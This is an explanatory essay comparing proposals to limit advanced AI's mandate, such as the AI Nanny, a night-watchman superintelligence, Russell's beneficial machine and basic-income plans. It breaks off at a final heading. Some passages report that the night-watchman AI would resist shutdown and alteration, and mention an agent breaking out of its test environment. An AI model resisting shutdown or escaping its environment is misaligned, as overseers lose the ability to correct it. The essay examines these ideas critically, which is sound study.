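# Should advanced AI limit itself to meeting material needs and leave the rest to humans?

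## What would it mean for an AI to meet material needs and stop there?

One proposal for governing very capable AI is to limit it to guaranteeing everyone the material means of life, while people stay in charge of culture, politics, relationships and how they spend their days. The proposal covers AI systems well beyond today's, up to superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human or human institution in nearly every field.

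In an ordinary town, such a system would run the farms and freight so that every household has food. It would also maintain the houses, keep the power on, and treat the sick. If a couple asked it whether they should marry, it would decline to say. It would leave a disputed close election to the officials and the courts, and if the school board wanted a new curriculum, the board would have to write it. The AI might well handle all three matters better than the townspeople, but it would refrain because they fall outside its mandate.

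An AI's mandate is the set of purposes for which it may act on its own authority, as distinct from what it is able to do. A central bank also has a mandate. Its economists could draft a good school budget, but the law gives the bank no authority to set one. The mandate of the AI in the town is basic provision, which means guaranteeing everyone food, water, shelter, energy and medical care, or the income to buy them. The limits of that list are hard to set, since medical care may or may not include mental health care. A broad mandate also covers non-material goods such as relationships, wisdom or good government.

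### Purpose and capability

Limiting what an AI is for is different from limiting how capable it may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for the second kind, limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing a threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

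The suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts the text as well, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

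Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, replied within the week in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised loss as a research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss describes a model after its first stage of training, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Kaplan warned that the measure therefore misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could game it, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

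In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates that among models whose weights anyone can download, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did at the open-weight frontier. If the same held for the leading labs' closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity alone could at most halve the speed of progress.

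Stephen Downes, who writes on learning technology, was blunter, calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits in a commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026). That seems fair to the text, which, as Constantin noted, includes no number for the first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty. It is perhaps less fair to the company, which reports that in September, after an agent had broken out of its test environment, it put the training and testing of its strongest models on hold, though a pause by one firm is far from a shared rule.

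Even if all of this were fixed and every lab kept to a well-measured cap, the cap would not settle what the AI is for. OpenAI pairs its limit with a very wide purpose, to "maximize human empowerment", and its examples range from new businesses to national security. A model below the cap could still advise on every marriage in the country, while an AI with no cap could confine itself to supplying grain and insulin. An AI confined in this way would not have to be weak. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, makes this point about AI that only answers questions, arguing that anyone able to build a good one could probably also build a generally capable AI.

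### A scale of mandates

The narrowest mandate that has been discussed in any depth is security only, which means preventing war and catastrophe with no duty to provide goods. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes an artificial superintelligence that would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences that might overpower it, but would leave one-off murders to national police. Its purpose would be narrow, but its capability would keep growing without a set limit because it would have to stay ahead of everyone else's AI. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives a social safety net as an example of what such a state leaves out, so people could still go hungry under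 a security-only mandate.

An AI that met material needs and stopped there would provide a safety net. *The Solved World*, an essay on what superintelligence would do to human agency, considers an arrangement in which the AI handles medicine and logistics while people keep control of relationships, creative work, moral choices and political life. The essay presents this as the best objection to its thesis, then rejects it, arguing that areas an AI has set aside for human choice are "enclosures".

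An AI might instead change the conditions under which everybody acts and then leave individuals alone. *Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) compares this to judges following precedent, which may miss the best outcome in a given case but gives people a predictable setting in which to plan their own futures. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could help in the same way, by improving the rules the world runs on while keeping them stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. People would learn how these rules work and plan around them, as aircraft designers do with gravity, rather than ask for exceptions.

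Advice on request corresponds to what Bostrom calls an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. *Superintelligence 15* discusses it alongside the genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one.

An AI that actively promotes flourishing goes further, because it acts on a view of what is good for people. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Oxford, call for AI that stays safe and also actively supports human and ecological flourishing. Flourishing here includes health, meaning, character and close relationships. To avoid paternalism, which means steering people for their own good without their consent, they propose that users and communities choose the goals. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) is more ambitious and would make flourishing a governing objective for AI and for whole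 economies, with a "return on flourishing" to complement financial return. Someone has to define that quantity before a system can maximise it, and a single number for an economy leaves people less room to define flourishing for themselves.

Full stewardship, in which the AI runs human affairs generally, is at the far end of the range. The usual reference point is Bostrom's sovereign, which Pablo's encyclopaedia entry *Sovereign AI* defines as an AI that acts autonomously in the world in pursuit of potentially long-range objectives. Strictly, that definition concerns how the AI acts rather than how much it covers, so it fits both the night watchman, which has one objective, and a full steward, whose objectives cover nearly all human affairs.

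Consider how each mandate would apply when a town's main factory closes.

| Mandate | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Security only | Nothing, unless the closure leads to large-scale violence |
| Basic provision | Makes sure that every household still has food, a home, power and medical care |
| Better background rules | Nothing case by case; a standing rule that everyone knew in advance, such as automatic insurance, takes effect |
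| Advice on request | Answers the workers who ask about retraining or moving |
| Active promotion of flourishing | Looks for isolation and loss of purpose as well, and offers help with them |
| Full stewardship | Decides what becomes of the town, and perhaps whether the factory closes at all |

The order of these mandates is rough, because an oracle does less in the world than a night watchman but may speak on any subject, including a marriage or an election. Mandates can also combine. For example, an AI could both feed people and answer their questions.

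### Who sets the limit

An AI might keep to basic provision because of its own values, even if it were able and perhaps permitted to do more. Yudkowsky writes that people want to steer their own lives, not merely to believe they are steering, and an AI that respected this wish would leave some outcomes to them. The AI would still decide where the limit lies, and so which parts of life people keep. The complaint about enclosures in *The Solved World* therefore applies most directly to this case.

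Engineers could instead build the limit in. Bostrom distinguishes motivation selection, which shapes an AI's goals, from capability control, which restricts what it can do. In practice, capability control blurs the line between purpose and capability, because withholding the means is one way to enforce a limit on purposes. An AI with no access to ballots or voter rolls will have trouble settling an election, however intelligent it is. The developer can change a built-in limit by retraining the system or giving it new tools.

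The limit could also be set by law. A statute or treaty would bind the companies and governments that operate the AI as well as the system itself, and changing it would take a public decision. But it would be hard to enforce against a system more capable than its enforcers, or against an operator who controls such a system.

Most serious schemes would need more than one of these. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the major powers first sign a compromise that lists the AI's duties. The builders then train the AI on that text, much as companies now train models on a "model spec", a document that sets out how a model should behave. They open the process so that each power can check for hidden loyalties. Later changes would need a consensus of the major powers, and the AI would resist anyone who tried to alter it any other way. This resistance would protect the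 limit from a coup, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake in the original text without that consensus.

### Where things stand

As of December 2026, no AI has the authority to feed a country, let alone govern one. But many people use AI for work, advice and company. Laukkonen and colleagues cite a figure of more than a billion people a month for standalone AI systems. This is nearly the reverse of the imagined town, since chatbots will discuss a user's marriage but don't guarantee anyone food.

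So the question concerns both future systems and the habits that companies and users are forming now. The companies' stated hopes already go well beyond material needs. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, looked forward to "widespread flourishing" and to more meaningful lives for most people. A few weeks later Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, which made washing and carrying water easier and also brought news and music by radio. The comparison can support either side, because the power company supplied only electricity and left households to decide how to spend their evenings, but electricity changed those evenings anyway. In the same plan, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, they called full automation "unfulfilling". Such statements express intentions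 and neither give any AI a mandate nor rule one out.

### Why income trials are relevant

There is no AI provider to study yet, so the nearest evidence comes from people who have had some of their material needs met by other means. Researchers have tested unconditional cash transfers, which people receive without having to work, spend the money in a certain way or report on it. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular transfer of this kind to everyone in a society, and most trials test only parts of it. The link to AI comes partly from the industry itself. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, notes that Altman has proposed giving people a share of the productivity that AI generates, and that Elon Musk has argued for a government-funded "universal high income".

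Development economists, who study how poor countries and households become less poor, have long asked whether money is enough or whether people also need training, health services or working institutions. An AI's designers would face much the same choice between providing only the basics and providing more.

Evidence from payment trials only partly applies to a superintelligence that meets everyone's material needs. Trial payments are usually modest and temporary, so recipients have good reason to keep their jobs. Their neighbours also keep working, which maintains existing customs and expectations. The payer is typically a research group or a government with limited power over anyone, whereas a superintelligence that supplied all the food would have a great deal of power. A trial can show how a payment affected certain people over a certain period. If everyone received it permanently, prices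 and wages would also change, and there would be no group without the payment to compare with.

### How to read a trial

The US study by the research organisation OpenResearch, which Mureithi describes, has the usual design. About 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and the researchers compared their working hours with those of a control group of similar people who did not get that payment. Without a control group, researchers could mistake the effect of a recession for the effect of the cash. A recession would cut both groups' hours, so the difference between the groups shows the effect of the payment.

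That works only if the groups were alike to begin with, which is why people were assigned at random. If people had chosen whether to join the paid group, the more desperate or the more organised might have signed up first, and the gap would partly reflect that. With a lottery, the groups differ only by chance, and those differences shrink as the groups grow.

Hours and dollars are easy to interpret, but researchers measure many of the outcomes that matter here, such as wellbeing, with questionnaires that have arbitrary scales. They therefore often state the effect size in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose a lottery splits people into two groups, and after a year the recipients average 64 on a 100-point wellbeing scale while the control group averages 60. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the effect size is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2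 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average recipient scores higher than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though a small gain across a whole population may matter a lot.

Even a fair lottery leaves chance differences between groups, so a careful report also gives a range. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval in this example runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points, or 0.08 to 0.32 standard deviations. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. An interval that includes zero does not prove that there was no effect. Mureithi's report of "no significant improvement in physical health" among the OpenResearch recipients means that the data could not distinguish the effect from zero. The width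 of the interval determines how much benefit or harm remains possible.

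## Which limited mandates have been proposed?

Few texts propose that an AI should provide for people's material needs and do nothing else. *The Solved World* describes this arrangement but rejects it. Proposals that share part of the idea are more common. One would have an AI end scarcity and also police dangerous technology, while another would have it keep the peace but not provide for material needs. In others, an AI could help with almost anything but would hold back where its help might do harm. The heads of the large AI companies instead describe an income that people would receive from the wealth AI creates.

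### An AI that ends scarcity and then leaves

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel came closest to proposing an AI limited to meeting material needs. His AI would have a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers. It would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes, and would have a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would draw on worldwide surveillance and act through driverless cars, building automation systems and a huge number of robots.

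Goertzel's main purpose was to protect people from dangerous technologies, not to end scarcity. He expected technology to let ever smaller groups do ever greater damage. He doubted that regulators could keep up, and thought that if one country stopped its research, others would see an opportunity. No one knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably respect human values. A mildly superhuman one looked much easier, and it could block dangerous technologies while people worked on the harder problem.

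Goertzel's AI Nanny arrangement would end within 200 years, a number he called somewhat arbitrary. It is named after a nanny who watches over children until they grow up and then leaves. The name is a little misleading, because the AI would hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI, not back to humans. A journal version of the proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allowed for an AI that would permanently prevent the singularity, a runaway advance in machine intelligence.

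The Nanny's goals do not reserve culture or politics for people, but the AI would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This rule protects popular customs better than unpopular ones. For example, the AI would control robot teachers, and most people might not object if it took over the schools of a small sect.

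Goertzel answered several objections, including the worry that so much power would corrupt the AI. He replied that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. He had no full answer to the objection that nobody can specify the goals precisely. He said the AI would have to remain open to being told it had misread them, but conceded that it might misread that instruction too.

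According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a fully friendly AI. If so, a Nanny would give researchers little extra time, because they would have to do the hard research before building it. Much the same might be true of an AI limited to meeting material needs, since it would need a good grasp of what people want just to tell a home from a storage unit, or treatment from confinement.

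### An AI that keeps the peace

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes broader duties than its title suggests. An alignment researcher wrote it sometime after April 2025, following a week's visit to Forethought, which does not endorse it. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had considered a very similar idea in 2022, under nearly the same name.

The night-watchman proposal is modelled on Nozick's night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force, for example by dismantling militias that might stop it from protecting anyone. Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a state that does more than this itself violates rights, because it must take from some people to help others. The proposal instead keeps the AI's mandate small so that the United States and China will both accept it, in a scenario where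 they are racing towards superintelligence, are only a year or two away from it, and are at real risk of war.

Most of the AI's duties follow from Nozick's two jobs. It would stop genocides, invasions and bioterrorism. If it saw a country preparing to invade another, it would first warn the government that the attack would fail, and if the government went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would have to watch the world to do this, but as unobtrusively as possible. It could audit rival superintelligences instead of preventing them from being built, and it would resist shutdown and tampering.

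Three further duties are harder to derive from Nozick. First, the AI would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early. The author compares such a claim to a treaty in 1700 that gave England the rest of the Milky Way in exchange for its share of Canada. The signers could not have spoken for later generations and would not have understood how much they were giving away. Second, the AI would prevent other arrangements that might become permanent, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to enforce its rule. Third, it would prevent underhanded tactics in negotiations between countries, including extortion. That would involve it heavily in ordinary diplomacy. One commenter noted that most bargaining is underhanded in some sense, because it uses whatever leverage one side has over the other.

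The author claims three advantages for the scheme:

- Some version of it could win the support of every major power.
- The AI would keep humanity safe in the short run, because it would be by far the most capable system in the world.
- It would settle almost nothing permanently, so people could make the larger decisions later, when they were wiser and more secure.

The argument for the first advantage is an analogy with the US Constitution. The American states disagreed about the slave trade and about representation, but they compromised because almost any union was better for them than none. Similarly, the powers might have to accept an exception that let China invade Taiwan, an outcome the author would regret. The analogy offers limited reassurance, because the compromise over slavery ended in civil war about seventy years later.

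The same consensus of major powers that could amend the AI's duties could also retire the AI. The rules would not name the United States or China, because either might matter much less in a hundred years. People today would likewise not want to live under an old treaty that gave great power to the Vatican. A panel of people or AIs could interpret ambiguous text, as courts interpret statutes, or the AI could work out what such a panel would agree on. The whole arrangement is intended as a transition. Countries might later form a world government, and the AI would not stop them as long as nobody was coerced.

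Several commenters thought the scheme was too demanding. One doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort, and thought the extra duties would make the agreement fail. Another asked how the AI would define aggression, and whether it would count as an invasion if China sent police to arrest people in Taiwan. The same commenter asked whether the AI would intervene, or let anyone else do so, if a government began to kill a regional minority and the region tried to secede. A third pointed out that countries now negotiate knowing that war is possible. Once war is impossible, every later bargain depends on what happens if the talks fail. On Earth the fallback could be existing property rights, but nobody owns the rest of the galaxy yet.

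Others feared the AI itself. To one commenter, a global monopoly on force, with the surveillance to maintain it, seemed alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. The commenter preferred a future that emphasised freedom and faster progress on defensive technologies, but was open to several watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to the one that suited them.

The opposite complaint was that anyone able to align a superintelligence well enough for this job might do better to have it maximise flourishing. The author's hopes for broad support suggest the reply that governments with very different ideas of a good life can still agree that they don't want a war. They might also agree on food and basic medicine, since few governments want their citizens to starve, though they disagree a great deal about who should pay.

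Forethought extended the idea to space colonies in August 2026. A central government could not respond to a crime in another galaxy for millions of years, so every probe leaving the solar system would carry its own AI watchman. The watchman would enforce respect for property and prevent anyone from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves. The watchmen might also collect taxes to fund public goods, which would give them a somewhat larger role than Nozick allowed.

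People could update the code, for instance by a vote, and the watchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Forethought acknowledges that a bad code might become permanent and that one bug could disable every watchman at once. It would probably oppose the proposal if nobody could guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow code.

### Better rules and no meddling

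The Nanny and the night watchman both respond to danger, while *Free to Optimize* is about the harm that help can do. Yudkowsky describes two ways a strong helper may weaken people. The help may be so effective that outcomes no longer depend on what people choose, and in one of his examples even a $250 gift can have this effect. Or people may trust the help so completely that they stop using their own strength. Some parents weaken their children this way by giving them a trust fund of a hundred million dollars, which leaves them with things to do but not much reason to do them.

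His solution is a world with better, stable rules and no "meddling gods" beyond them. He calls this a lower bound, meaning that anyone with a different plan should show that it is at least as good. He doesn't list the rules, so it is unclear whether they would guarantee anyone food. Such rules could probably cover basic needs, though. A rule that delivers the same monthly ration to every household is stable and easy to plan around, provided the AI never adjusts the ration to reward or correct anyone.

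Yudkowsky notes that modern law is too complicated to serve as a model because no single person can know all of it. A commenter on the essay suggests that anyone should be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Another commenter doubts that good rules could be so simple. For instance, a rule against starvation takes one line to write, but applying it requires someone to find out who is hungry and why. If only a superhuman mind can apply the rules, that mind will still be governing people.

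In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky pictures a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, and vanish once nobody needed it. His reasons are partly personal, since his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He also cites a finding from psychology that people are happier when they steer their own lives.

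Yet Yudkowsky thinks he must not build this vision into an AI, because programmers should not impose their own philosophy on everyone else. He thinks they should have the AI work out which values all of humanity would agree on after long reflection, and act on those. The AI might or might not arrive at a limited mandate. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that a preference for such a procedure is still a preference, and that many people would treat an attempt to put the world under it as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who divides a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it, even if both are doing what they want.

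That seems right about dividing pies, but it does not settle who may do the dividing. If people value control over their own future for its own sake, the procedure might also lead to the conclusion that no AI should run the world, even unobtrusively.

### Help that holds back

In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a machine's only purpose should be to realise human preferences, whatever subjects they concern. The machine would start out uncertain about these preferences and learn about them from what people do. One such preference is not to become so dependent on machines that people lose their own abilities, which Russell calls enfeeblement. A properly designed machine would therefore sometimes refuse to help, much as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces.

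Russell illustrates the danger with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and people do little except give and listen to lectures. He considers such a future a disaster and mentions it alongside nuclear war and climate change. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, mostly because civilisation would otherwise have collapsed. Schools, grades and Nobel prizes reward this effort. He thinks the whole culture of learning could decay very quickly if machines make the effort unnecessary.

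His limit therefore doesn't follow the division between material needs and everything else. A machine that observed it might refuse to cook for someone who ought to learn how, but help a couple through a quarrel if that would make them better at handling the next one. An AI with a mandate for basic provision would supply the dinner and stay out of the quarrel. If people learn mainly because they have to, an AI that met all their material needs would remove much of the pressure to learn, even if it did nothing else. So Russell's worry supports restraint, but it also gives reason to doubt that limiting AI to material needs is enough.

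Russell's machine would also act as a parent, deciding when people were better off without its help, and some people would disagree with its decisions.

*Humble Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, proposes an AI that doubts its own judgement. He compares it to a professor who could easily out-argue any undergraduate about Kant but still allows that the student may be right. A humble AI would test its ideas in small steps, wait to see how others react, and seek the approval of people and of AIs with different designs or goals. It would present arguments but would not manipulate anyone. Schwitzgebel worries about everyone doing whatever they calculate to be best. If 99% of people think an action would make things worse, but one person is enough to carry it out, the remaining 1% will get their way.

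Schwitzgebel mentions two precedents, Edmund Burke and ancient Daoism. Burke argued after the French Revolution that old institutions have proved themselves over time and that sudden change has effects nobody can foresee. Schwitzgebel reads Daoism as a warning against intruding on others. A Daoist superintelligence might look at people as a nature lover looks at wild animals, and let life take its sometimes painful course. A commenter, Jared Harris, warned that such an AI could come to preserve people as a kind of scenery, whatever they wanted, or manage them without their noticing. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

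The Daoist version would also provide poorly for material needs because it would be reluctant to intervene, like a nature lover who doesn't feed the deer in a hard winter. The cautious version could meet those needs, but perhaps slowly. Because it seeks wide agreement and runs a small trial before each step, it might be well suited to reforming a pension system but too slow to stop a famine.

### Smaller goals, or no agent

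*De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* would deny AI agents expansive goals, those for which more is always better. It warns that aligning AI with human values may make some problems worse, because whoever chooses the values could fix them for the whole future, and it questions whether people alive today have any right to do that. Meeting basic needs is a fairly restrained goal, because an AI pursuing it has no use for more farmland once everyone has enough to eat, while a goal such as maximising happiness has no stopping point.

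The physicist Anthony Aguirre would not build the autonomous system at all. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, he argues that AI should remain a human tool. People would not build superintelligence, or general AI that they cannot control, at least for a while. They would build many other kinds of AI, along with institutions to manage them. In the imagined town, software might forecast the harvest and design the drugs, but people would run the farm and the clinic. The AI would have no mandate to limit. People would give up whatever only an autonomous superintelligence could have provided, and supporters and critics of Aguirre's plan will disagree about how much that is.

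### People provide and AI pays

Governments could guarantee material support without putting an AI in charge of it, by taxing the wealth that AI produces and paying it out. Several heads of AI companies have proposed something like this.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes the most conditional case, in an essay that Knight (2026) quotes in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*. He argues that if AI displaces many workers and permanently lowers the demand for labour, long-term income support for a significant part of the workforce will probably be necessary. This might be a universal basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains.

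Knight describes a May 2026 interview with The Atlantic in which Sam Altman said he no longer believed that fixed cash payments alone could handle the economic changes AI will bring. He favoured "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of computing power, or public wealth funds, through which citizens would own part of the AI economy. Unlike a fixed payment, the value of these stakes would rise and fall with AI companies' earnings, which makes them a weaker guarantee of food. A household given computing power would also have to sell or rent out its share before it could buy food.

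Elon Musk promises the most. At the White House in September, he said that AI and robots would most likely bring an age of abundance, with a "universal high income" and better healthcare for all, as reported in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026). A high income for everyone would go well beyond basic provision. In remarks that Knight quotes, Musk also predicts that work will become optional within 20 years and that nobody will need to save. At Tesla's shareholder meeting in early December, he called superintelligence combined with humanoid robots the only path to a good future that he could foresee, according to the Chinese news report *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (凤凰网科技, 2026). He has a commercial interest in this path, since he expects humanoid robots to bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue in the long run.

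These plans share money but don't limit what else an AI may do. An AI that pays for everyone's groceries through taxes could also write the school curriculum, unless another rule prevented it. The plans are attractive because a legislature could raise the payment or change its terms without asking the AI. But the legislature would have to tax some of the world's most powerful companies, and former US labour secretary Robert Reich, whom Knight also quotes, asks where the political will for that is supposed to come from.

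The table sets the proposals side by side.

| Proposal | What the AI does | What it leaves alone | How long it lasts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny | Helps end scarcity, disease and involuntary death; blocks dangerous technology | Anything a strong majority would oppose | Up to 200 years, or for ever in one version | Buys time to design a better AI |
| Night watchman | Stops wars, catastrophes, rival superintelligences, early claims to space and extortion | Ordinary crime; how to divide the universe | Until the major powers agree to retire it | Rivals can agree on peace |
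| Watchman on every space probe | Protects property; prevents cosmic disasters and vast suffering | Each colony's self-government | Perhaps until galaxies can no longer affect one another | Distant authorities would act too late |
| Better rules | Gives the world stable rules that people can understand | Individual cases | Until nobody needs it | People want to steer their own lives |
| Russell's beneficial machine | Serves human preferences of every kind | Help that would enfeeble people | No set term | Dependence erodes skill and autonomy |
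| Humble superintelligence | Argues its case, tests small steps, seeks agreement | Manipulation and acting alone | No set term | Even a superior mind may be wrong |
| Restraint by design | Pursues modest goals | Goals for which more is always better | No set term | No single set of values should fix the future |
| AI as a tool | Carries out tasks under human control | Autonomous action | At least for a while | Brings benefits without loss of control |
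| Amodei's income support | Generates profits for governments to tax | Who gets what | Long term, if demand for labour falls permanently | Many people may lose their earnings |
| Altman's compute or wealth funds | Generates wealth that citizens partly own | Who gets what | No set term | Fixed cash payments alone are not enough |
| Musk's universal high income | Produces abundant goods and services, with robots | Nothing specified | No set term | Ends poverty and makes work optional |

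## What is the case for letting AI do more?

An AI that met only material needs would leave much suffering in place. People with good homes can be depressed, lonely or married to someone violent, and a well-fed country can have a government that jails its critics. If a superintelligence could easily help with these problems, and people wanted the help, whoever wrote its mandate would have to explain why it should refuse.

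### Help that costs almost nothing

In an example by the philosopher Peter Singer, a passer-by can save a child drowning in a shallow pond but would muddy their clothes doing so. Nearly everyone thinks the passer-by must save the child. A superintelligence would constantly be in a similar position, able to help people with little sacrifice. For example, it could talk for an hour with a widower who has spoken to nobody for days, using only a little electricity. A mandate limited to material needs would be a poor excuse for not doing so.

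The best reply is that people can lose something when an AI helps, because its help can replace occasions on which they would have helped one another or learned to cope. The widower, for example, might have phoned his sister instead. Nobody would notice the loss in any single case. A rule can also be worth keeping even if it sometimes leads to the wrong result, which is why judges apply statutes they dislike. But this defence is more convincing for the widower than for a child whose father beats her. An AI that delivered the child's dinner and ignored her bruises would be hard to defend, so a limited mandate would probably need an exception for violence.

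The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold argue that safety itself requires machines that are morally better than people, because people ignore the suffering of strangers and a powerful AI that copied them would amplify their faults. Such machines might guide us to a much better world, but they might also remove freedoms we now take for granted, such as the freedom to favour our own group. Price and Vold point out that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as it was with slavery and child labour. But they worry that the machines might restrict us so skilfully that we would not notice we were living in a "well-curated moral zoo".

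I think that worry is the stronger half of the essay. People argued for the laws against child labour, passed them and could have repealed them. An AI that replaced a bad government would have to decide which governments are bad, often against the wishes of millions who had voted for them.

### Safe, but with no aim

Another argument for a broad mandate is that avoiding harm doesn't give an AI a positive goal. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes two standards. Minimalist alignment ties an AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes. Maximalist alignment matches it to the correct or best scheme of values for a whole society or the whole world. Gabriel accepts the reason for minimalism, that maximizing almost any single measure could be bad for people. But he thinks we may eventually need to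 go further, because a safe and reliable AI could still fall far short of what is best or what people truly want.

This distinction concerns the standard an AI must meet rather than the purposes a mandate would give it. For example, a chatbot that discusses divorce without doing damage meets the minimalist standard, even though the subject is far from a material need.

Basic provision resembles what philosophers call satisficing, which requires only that people have enough of certain goods. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can over time. Gabriel notes that this suits moral theories that maximise something, such as utilitarianism, but that it is less clear how to use the method to teach an agent to stop at "enough" or to respect rights. Researchers have looked for ways around this, including the quantilizer, an agent that is indifferent between the outcomes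 in a top tier instead of always choosing the best one. The usual training methods may therefore favour open-ended goals even if the AI's mandate has a natural stopping point.

The reply to the argument about aims is that people can supply their own. Roads, for example, help people get to weddings without being built around a view of the good life. Gabriel himself thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true morality. Limiting AI to material needs might be one such principle.

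### Positive alignment

*Positive Alignment* is the most detailed recent attempt to give AI a positive aim without imposing one. Laukkonen and colleagues borrow the mathematical idea of an attractor, a state that a changing system tends to settle into, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. A chatbot's negative attractors include flattery, manipulation and confidently making things up. Safety rules steer the system away from these, but leave it with a wide range of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". A positive attractor would be a stable pattern of behaviour that does people good, and a model that settled into it would stay out of the negative ones.

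They hope this would also make AI safer. Developers now tend to correct failures one at a time, sometimes after the harm is done. A model that aimed to help users understand would have less reason to flatter them in the first place. They support this mainly by analogy with psychology, which long concentrated on illness and later found that building people's strengths could also reduce psychiatric symptoms. Whether the analogy holds for language models is an open empirical question.

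By their definition, a safe AI should support flourishing in a way that is "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored". Pluralistic means the AI allows for different ideas of a good life, and polycentric means many institutions oversee it instead of one.

They do not settle on a single theory of flourishing. They describe four families of theory, which equate a good life with:

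- happiness
- getting what one wants, including what one would want if better informed
- having certain goods, such as close relationships and knowledge, whether or not one wants them
- developing virtues and using human abilities well.

These can conflict. A man who has just lost his wife may want to be left alone, feel happier with a film on, and be better off in the long run if a friend comes round. Laukkonen and colleagues expect an AI to balance all four, and they accept that a good life may include struggle and even suffering. One of their tests is whether the AI works as a scaffold or a crutch. As a scaffold, it helps a person finish the task and build the skills to do it alone next time.

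The safeguard against paternalism is that the AI's goals are "user-authored". One person can choose an AI that simply follows instructions, and another can choose one that supports long-term growth. Laukkonen and colleagues call the second choice consented guidance, because the user authorises the AI to bring their daily behaviour into line with their own higher goals. It is technocratic imposition if a company or ministry sets those goals instead.

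The safeguard doesn't settle what the AI should do when a user's own requests conflict, as when a smoker who has asked for help quitting then asks where she can buy cigarettes at midnight. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that an AI's memory could give reflective values priority over impulsive requests, which would make the system a curator of the user's flourishing, but they leave open when it may resist what a user says she wants. Users and communities can also disagree. If a strict religious community and a doubting teenager both have the right to set the AI's goals, somebody has to decide whose goals it follows with the teenager.

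Experiments in letting the public help write AI's rules have been modest so far. Laukkonen and colleagues describe one in which the Collective Intelligence Project, working with Anthropic, recruited a representative group of about a thousand people to draft principles for a model. The model trained on them showed less social bias and did equally well on standard benchmarks. OpenAI also surveyed more than a thousand people and changed some of its rules where the public disagreed with them. But the company kept the final decision and rejected some proposals as too risky, including custom political content.

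### What people would want if they knew more

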